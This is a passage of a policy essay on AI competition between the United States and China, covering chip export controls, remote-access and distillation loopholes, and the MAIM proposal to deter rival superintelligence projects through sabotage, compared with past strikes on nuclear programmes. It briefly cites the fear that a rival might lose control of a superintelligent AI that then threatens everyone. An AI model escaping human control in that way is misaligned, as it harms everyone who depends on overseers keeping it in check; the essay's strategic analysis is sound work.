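Some finished chips are smuggled past the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In early 2025, Amodei told Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, that the controls were never really meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000, some of them probably smuggled. A million chips would be much harder to hide, he said, because they would cost tens of billions of dollars, perhaps nearly $100 billion.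 His figures imply a price of roughly $50,000 to $100,000 a chip, at which the servers in the Supermicro case would hold 25,000 to 50,000 chips. If the charges are true, one smuggling ring could have supplied about as many chips as Amodei thought DeepSeek had, but supplying a million would have required an operation at least twenty times as large.

A Chinese company can also use chips located abroad over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026 this was largely legal, because American rules covered selling chips but not renting out their computing power. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese firms. *Commerce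 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and the chipmaker Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, reduces a developer's need for chips because it saves some of the experiments and data collection that went into the original. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It notes that distillation still requires a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would also make copying harder. Amodei told Schneider that a copied model often has recognisable mannerisms, but he expected distillation to remain a problem, like everything else in cybersecurity.

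The surest way to stop foreigners from copying a model is to deny them access to it. The American Action Forum, a research group, reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But Anthropic also wants the rest of the world to rely on American AI, and any customer who can query a model can collect its answers for use in copying it.

### The controls in December 2026

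The United States has loosened some export controls while tightening others. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The bureau used to refuse licences by default, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers each application on its merits. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists some of the conditions: the United States must have enough of the chips for itself, an American third party must test them, and the seller must check who will use them, including remotely. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

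The bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company.

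According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of a chip's power. An H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

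The rule leaves some gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, which would be of little use for one large training run but adequate for experiments or serving customers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, but the same chips can often train a language model, so somebody has to check how they are used. And the bureau will decide on licences case by case rather than ban the trade outright.

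The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts American-owned customers there if the exporter meets reporting requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, selling such chips to Chinese subsidiaries in any country already required a licence, and had done so since November 2023.

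Congress may go further. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would update export-control law to cover cloud computing, according to Wise. Several other bills may pass as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed them on 3 December. The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December.

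### How far behind China is

Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, a gap that grows from 25-fold to 50-fold. Another study Anthropic cites estimates a gap of about 11-fold if Washington tightens its controls. The two estimates are compatible because the first compares the two companies' production, while the second compares all the compute that each country's developers can use, including what China gets from other manufacturers or already has.

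The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. In May Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December.

Other researchers produced the compute figures, but Anthropic chose which to cite, and it has a commercial interest in the controls. It competes with the companies they restrict, and it says those companies copy its products. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell them chips. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who say that a chip shortage is holding them back, but it suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. The executives may have their own motives, but they have little obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness to investors.

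A rough calculation can connect the compute gap to the lag in models. Amodei told Schneider that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Suppose American developers have *G* times as much compute as Chinese developers, and that both sides benefit equally from falling costs. With a fixed stock of chips, the Chinese developers can match an American model after

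lag in years = log *G* / log 4

By this calculation, an 11-fold gap amounts to a lag of about 21 months. If the Chinese developers also double their stock of chips every year, their effective compute grows eightfold a year and the lag falls to 14 months.

The calculation ignores talent, data and copying, and assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into their best model. Both answers still fall within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks better controls could secure. That makes its forecast plausible, but only if China can no longer use smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. The present lag is only several months, and Anthropic attributes the difference to those three things and to talented Chinese researchers.

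### What a delay is worth

The difference between a lag of 12 months and one of 24 depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose some useful ability, such as the number of software flaws a model can find in a week, doubles at regular intervals. The table shows how many times better the leader's model would be.

| Ability doubles every | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |
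| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |

Doubling a rival's lag squares the advantage, so a second year of lag matters far more when progress is fast. A longer lag also leaves more time for safety work. Amodei suggested to Schneider that the United States could use six months of a two-year lead to make its own models safe. If ability doubles every six months, this would cut the American advantage from 16 times to 8, still twice what a 12-month lead would give with no time used for safety.

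These ratios can mislead, however, because for some abilities, reaching a threshold matters more than exceeding it. Suppose an American model can break into well-defended power grids. The lag gives American engineers one or two years to repair their own grid before they face an attacker with similar abilities. After that, the ability to find 16 times as many flaws may add little if one flaw is enough to cause a blackout.

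Preventing China from building AGI is far harder than delaying it. By the same formula, holding China back for ten years would require a compute gap of 4 to the power of 10, or about a million-fold. Even a perfect embargo would leave China the chips it already has, and as training becomes more efficient, those chips can produce models that once needed far more compute. Stopping Chinese AGI permanently would therefore require other measures, such as an agreement, or sabotage and strikes on Chinese data centres.

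Amodei thinks even a short delay can be worth having. He told Schneider that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. A two-year delay could matter a great deal if those years settle the balance of power. But if powerful AI takes until 2040 to transform armies and economies, the controls might have most of their effect too early, while giving China time and a reason to build its own chips.

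### Do controls help China's chipmakers?

Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for one of Huawei's. CSIS gives some evidence for this, arguing that American restrictions led Chinese companies and research institutes to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace, and won over some that had not been fully committed to the effort. When Washington cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese software companies, and its sense of urgency remained after Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

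Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips before the American controls of October 2022. China's Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund both began years earlier. Despite that funding, Chinese chipmakers still lag far behind. Anthropic also cites a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

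Both arguments can be partly right. Controls probably do make Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese chips, and they may already have made Beijing spend more. But even with guaranteed customers, Huawei would still lack an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Money and engineers can replace design software much faster than a machine that took decades to develop. The reply to Nvidia therefore depends heavily on the controls on chipmaking tools. If Washington withheld chips but let China buy the tools, it would create demand for Chinese chips and also help China make them.

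Amodei accepted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, which he called "an eternity" in AI. That estimate may be too long if AI speeds up chip research, as Anthropic expects it to. Chinese engineers could use a model that is a year behind the best American one and still work much faster than they do now.

The controls also cost American companies money. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology firms from March 2026, 56 percent reported that licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54 percent said they had lost business because of delays. Lost sales leave these companies less money for research, although the boom in demand for AI chips makes this less of a problem for Nvidia.

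### When denial becomes a bargaining chip

A chip control becomes coercive when Washington offers to lift it in return for something. The compliance condition from earlier was

(*p* − *a*) × *c* > *b*

China is already going without the chips, so *p*, the chance of harm if it refuses, is close to 1. If Washington intends to keep the export controls whatever China does, *a*, the chance of harm if it complies, is also close to 1. The controls then have no bargaining value, however much they harm China, as with the sanctions on Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

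Now suppose that *c* is 100 and Washington offers relief. If Beijing sees a 60 percent chance that the relief will last, *a* falls to 0.4 and the left side rises to 60, which is enough to justify any concession that harms China by less than 60. But Washington has to lift the control to keep its side of the bargain, and the control then stops slowing Chinese AI. Washington therefore cannot trade away a control during the critical years if the control is meant to last through them.

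According to CSIS, the United States had long kept export controls out of trade negotiations, until 2025. In April of that year it raised tariffs steeply, and China restricted exports of several rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In May, after the United States issued new guidance on Huawei's chips, China stopped rare-earth exports entirely. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics that has little to do with national security. In June China agreed to license rare-earth exports again. In return, the United States lifted its new restrictions and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Amodei had wanted the H20 banned because, although it is unsuitable for training models, it is good at running them.

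The deal is weak evidence that chip controls can extract concessions. The United States mostly regained access to materials it had been able to buy in March, and according to CSIS, China conceded nothing on AI. China had withheld those materials to compel the United States, and it got the H20 chip as part of the deal.

The two governments did the same again that autumn. In September Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Two weeks later China announced broad controls on rare earths, which would also cover foreign products containing Chinese materials. Both sides then suspended their new rules for a year.

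CSIS argues that such trades have damaged the controls. If Washington calls a restriction essential to national security and then lifts it in exchange for a trade concession, allies will wonder why they should lose business to support the next one. The Dutch government has less reason to stop ASML from selling to China if it expects Washington to change its mind. Bargaining over chips can therefore weaken the controls on chipmaking tools, on which much of the American lead depends.

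Washington reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026 without demanding anything from Beijing in return. The conditions that Baker McKenzie lists apply to sellers and customers, and none requires the Chinese government to change a policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that selling these chips while Congress was trying to restrict cloud access sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

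Beijing also has reason to doubt that a concession would bring lasting relief. According to CSIS, Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its main trade blacklist between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024. Many of the recent additions had helped Russia evade sanctions, but the pattern makes it easier for Chinese officials to believe that the real target is their country's technological rise. That belief raises *a* and makes any American offer worth less.

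Remote access might be easier to bargain with than chips because, as Amodei pointed out, a cloud provider can cut it off instantly, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Washington could grant licences under the November rule in exchange for, say, regular inspections, and withdraw them if the inspections stopped. But China might not offer much for remote access, for the same reason it might distrust a promise to share American AI.

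Denial also invites retaliation, which may hit allies first. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan, which processes rare earths for American industry. CSIS reports that rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 percent in the first two months. In July, after American lawmakers added three export-control measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The controls may also affect how Beijing weighs an attack on Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

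The AI Overwatch Act would force a choice between denying China advanced chips and using them to bargain, at least temporarily. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats pressured President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when the two met in September 2026. If the Act passes, Trump will not be able to offer Xi Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. Chinese developers will have to do without the chips for longer, and American negotiators will have one less thing to trade.

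## Stopping a rival's AI programme by threat or attack

Chip controls can slow Chinese AI but cannot stop it, so a government that wants to prevent Chinese AGI has to make Beijing stop or destroy what Chinese developers build. Those developers are already working towards AGI, so demanding that they not build it is compellence, even if Washington calls it deterrence. A threat could still deter a step they have not yet taken. Both governments would have to know what that step was, and the one making the threat would have to be able to detect it.

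The best-known attempt to design such a threat is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They named their regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with two reasons a state would fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might use it to develop weapons so quickly that no other country could defend itself, perhaps not even with nuclear weapons, or might lose control of the AI, which might then threaten everyone. They argue that a government expecting either outcome will act to prevent it.

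In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center, replied to the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect the decisive gap to open through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. A country only a few months behind when this began might never catch up.

Its government would try to stop the leader before then, first through espionage and then through covert sabotage of the project. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the leader a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to go further. The paper argues that if every government expects its rivals to act like this, none will dare to bid for dominance.

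*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses MAIM as one of several possible futures and says its stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. MAIM's supporters want governments to preserve both conditions deliberately. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, explain their escalation ladders in advance, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid hardening those sites in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout, and would eventually let each other inspect them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

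MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the saboteur acts before the feared capability exists, whereas a nuclear power retaliates only after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why an AI race lacks the restraint that nuclear weapons supplied. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

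(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage if the attempt fails, and *I* is the loss from acting at all. If *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and *π* is 0.9, the prize has to exceed about 122 for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the enemy hides its missiles and *π* falls to 0.1, the prize has to exceed 9,100. In the paper's model of an AGI race, *D* doesn't affect the choice, because a state that holds back is no safer when its rival can cause the same disaster. MAIM is meant to restore the penalty by making sure that a state that races loses its project.

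### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that a threat triggered by something as vague as "AGI" would not work. They propose drawing the line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation on its own. If Chinese developers have not reached that point, threatening them to keep them from reaching it is deterrence.

A line drawn at automated AI research is difficult to enforce because developers would reach it gradually. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up its own development. If AI does 40 percent of a laboratory's research one year, 60 percent the next and 80 percent the year after, the laboratory's work will change little from one day to the next. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for a slightly larger version of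 normal activity. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a developer could approach the line without meaning to.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably send more jets if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot one down.

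These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because a state can easily keep away from an unclear line that it has no need to approach. China, for instance, does not need to attack American power stations to run its economy. But AI developers approach recursion in their ordinary work. If the line is unclear, they will not know when to stop, and if they cross it before anyone objects, the threatening state has to make them go back.

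Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other governments can see much more easily. But China has already taken these steps, and the one it has not taken is the hardest to see. Because China already has large data centres, a demand to close them would be compellence.

### Seeing it in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that intelligence agencies may watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

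False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. In a hypothetical case, American agencies make 1,000 assessments of Chinese projects, and in 50 of them the project is close to recursion. If the agencies catch 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly raise the alarm in 10 percent of the others, they raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, about two out of three attacks would hit a project that posed no such danger.

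Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular. A government needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but to get them it has to threaten the rival over that line without knowing whether it has been crossed. It could threaten something else, such as factories unrelated to AI, but that would be a new demand backed by a wider threat. Arnold points out a further problem with spying, which is that information showing how far a rival has got may also show how to copy it.

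Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think states would at least do better to discuss red lines and inspections than to attack based on guesses. This is a fair defence of talks and inspections, but it does not show that threatening sabotage would bring them about.

A threat to attack also depends on having time to carry it out. Some people expect a recursion to produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to notice, decide and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and say that states could choose earlier red lines if those projections proved wrong. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement to hold back AI, links what deterrence requires to the physical time available for a response. That time could shrink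 as the technology improves, so a threat that worked one year might fail a year later.

Slow progress would also weaken the case for MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. He concludes that no single moment would offer absolute dominance, so none would justify an attack. MAIM therefore works only if progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for it to respond. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably meet both conditions.

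### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attack would be easier, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have poor security. Developers could disperse or protect their computers, but this would delay them and cost money.

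A determined state could probably do a great deal of damage, but it is less clear that the damage would last. A developer whose training run was sabotaged could go back to an earlier saved version. Abecassis had taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and he had never seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or missile strikes halt AI development. A few exercises are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well each attack works, but they fit his argument that sabotage mostly delays a project.

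If sabotage only buys time, it may not deter. RAND's 2025 critique pointed out that a state that halts its programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, namely the programme. A rough calculation, which comes from none of these works, shows how much this matters. Let *v* be what the finished project is worth to the state, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *k* any further harm the state suffers from being attacked. If stopping voluntarily is worth nothing, the state will stop only when

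*s* × *k* > (1 − *s*) × *v*

If *k* is zero, only certain sabotage would deter the state, because it loses nothing by trying. Suppose instead that *v* is 100. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, *k* has to be more than about 11, and the wasted investment alone might be that large. If it works half the time, *k* has to exceed 100. MAIM's supporters believe that superintelligence could bring world dominance, which would make *v* enormous, so a saboteur who might fail would have to threaten enormous harm too. Abecassis similarly thinks that MAIM would start as deterrence by denial and slide towards deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

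Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would delay a rival, but delay is a weaker result than deterring states from trying at all.

### What the victim would do

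A state that attacks a nuclear power's data centres has to consider the possibility of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case a threat to sabotage an American laboratory would be a bluff.

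Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who ask about retaliation are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a rival disrupts a project as soon as it looks dangerous, and that it does not matter whether anyone can prove who did it. This answers the worry that a saboteur might be unable to strike back after an attack, but not the worry that the victim of sabotage would retaliate.

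Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, though neither side would know in advance where the threshold lay. An attacker could also hope to stay anonymous, but attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. A threat to retaliate in kind would not necessarily deter a state that was losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI sector to cripple a stronger one.

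Better computer security would make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would have to rely on missiles alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. Yet American developers have good reasons to improve their security, including the theft and copying that Anthropic complains of, and each improvement would leave rivals with fewer options short of a missile strike.

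### A licence for Beijing

The argument for MAIM applies to any leading state, and in 2026 that is the United States, so Delaney treats China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt that all three will happen.

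Hendrycks and Khoja not only predict such attacks but also write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage the attempt is self-defence. On that principle, China could justify attacking American data centres by quoting Aschenbrenner on a decisive lead, or Amodei on an "eternal 1991". An American government that wanted to use MAIM against China would have to accept that its own AI programme was a legitimate target, or explain why the principle did not apply to the United States.

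The two sides would also disagree about who was upsetting the status quo. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. RAND's 2025 critique called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say a bid for dominance is also unilateral and coercive, and they expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. Until norms change, the state that attacks first will look like the aggressor.

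China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it can and try to use the technology better, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which no moment of defeat is approaching. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge preventive war unlikely. But they think a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's, so the leader might attack too.

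Some RAND analysts would rather make AI programmes harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to strike each other's programmes, and to disperse, conceal and protect their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over winning the race or restricting it. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to attack. If a rival hardened its laboratories and refused talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as a sign of belligerent intentions, whereas Mazarr would see the hardening as a way to remove the temptation to attack.

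### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop a rival's AGI, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Using statistical tests, they found three factors that made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and widely differing foreign policies.

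The United States and China fit that description fairly well, having fought each other in Korea. But the study is about when states attack, not whether attacks work. No attacker in the period destroyed the nuclear facilities of a country that already had the bomb. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991 but missed.

The United States considered using force to stop China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help to stop it, or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials examined options from covert sabotage to air strikes, but a State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political costs and risks. The officials could not be sure of finding every important site, and China could rebuild.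 That September President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked.

China carried out its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest ahead. Less than eight years later, President Nixon met Mao in Beijing. Kennedy had intensely feared a nuclear China. If the United States had acted on that fear, it would never have learned that it could live with China having the bomb.

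In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the raid say that it deprived Saddam Hussein of plutonium, and Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq's effort had been drifting before the raid. Afterwards Saddam began a secret programme to enrich uranium, whose staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 by one commonly cited estimate. The raid may have increased the minimum time Iraq needed to build a bomb while making Saddam more determined to get one. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped him.

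Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor was more successful. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, cleared the site and is not known to have tried again. Syria was poor and had one large facility, which North Korea had helped to build. Israel also kept quiet about the raid at first, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the main example of sabotage by computer. Around 2009 and 2010, it damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 of them. Abecassis puts the damage at about 11 percent of the centrifuges the worm could have reached. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's programme vary, but Iran kept enriching uranium and soon had more centrifuges than before. Iran also built up its own hacking forces, which American officials later blamed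 for attacks on American banks.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years.

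Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, cannot say who was right, because Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. A year after the strikes, the agency had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The agency's last estimate was 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That uranium, enriched to 60 percent, would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

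The agency is also worried about the Isfahan plant, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors enter. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the agency as saying that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November 2026, Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reported that Iran had raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent, which is weapons grade. The attackers had not settled the matter by then. According to Small Wars Journal, a second war, again with American and Israeli forces on one side, had begun on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended.

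| Case | What the attacker destroyed | Delay | How the target reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Nothing; Washington decided against a strike | None | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor not yet in operation | Disputed | Began a larger, secret enrichment programme |
| Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | Denied it had one and did not retaliate |
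| Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed, probably short | Replaced them and built up its hacking forces |
| Iran, June 2025 | Most of its enrichment capacity | Months to two years, by American estimates | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

Hendrycks and Khoja used Iran as their comparison in September 2025, but later events pose a problem for their argument. MAIM requires each side to see the other's work, and the strikes left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's programme than before. Iran had let inspectors into the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and its enemies bombed both. If Washington asked China to open a data centre to inspectors, Chinese officials could reasonably fear that inspections would help identify targets.

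### Centrifuges and data centres

A data centre is easier to find than a buried enrichment plant because it is large, gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity. Iran demonstrated this in the 2026 war, when its drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Arab News' *War at the speed of AI*. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* cites a report that this may have been the first time a state deliberately attacked commercial data centres, and adds that transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace. Data centres also serve banks and hospitals, so an attack meant to stop AI research could seriously harm people who have no part in it.

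The models a data centre produces are much harder to destroy. Inspectors have lost track of Iranian uranium weighing less than half a tonne, and a trained model is easier to hide because it fits on a few drives. A developer can also keep copies in several cities or abroad. If Chinese spies had stolen an American model, bombing a Chinese data centre would reduce the number of copies China could run but would not remove the model. Researchers would also remember how to train another. Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge after the 1981 strike, but they needed years to produce the material for a bomb. Chinese engineers could start again as soon as they had enough working chips.

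An attack could delay an AI programme by destroying chips, particularly if export controls made them hard to replace. The delay would be hard to estimate because it would depend on how many chips survived elsewhere and how efficiently the developers could use them. Whenever China rebuilt, the attacker might have to strike again, as the United States and Israel did in Iran.

The largest difference is that China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when their enemies attacked them. The United States decided against striking China in 1964, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and notes that the two leading countries in AI are both nuclear powers.

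Nuclear weapons do not deter everything. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because defending Ukraine was not worth a nuclear war to the United States. China might likewise tolerate losing one data centre, especially if it could not prove who was responsible. But the case for attacking Chinese AI rests on the belief that superintelligence will determine which great powers survive. If Chinese leaders share that belief, they will see an attack on their AI programme as a threat to China's survival, and they keep nuclear weapons to prevent such threats.

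## Whether one AI lead can serve all three aims

A powerful AI model might help both to defend Taiwan and to catch chip smugglers, whereas an aircraft carrier can help only with the first. It could steer drones through jamming, find flaws in Chinese networks, search shipping records for diverted processors and help American negotiators judge what Beijing might accept. People who want a lead in AI seldom say which of the three aims it should serve, because they expect a general-purpose technology to help with all of them.

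### The case for a single strategy

Amodei gives perhaps the best reason to keep the aims together. He argues that defences, such as using drones against drones and improving security against hackers, will work only for a country whose AI is about as powerful as the attacker's. He also fears that a small lead could become a runaway one, so keeping level would be risky. If he is right, democracies cannot get the defensive part of a lead separately, since an AI that can protect Taiwan's networks can probably also break into China's.

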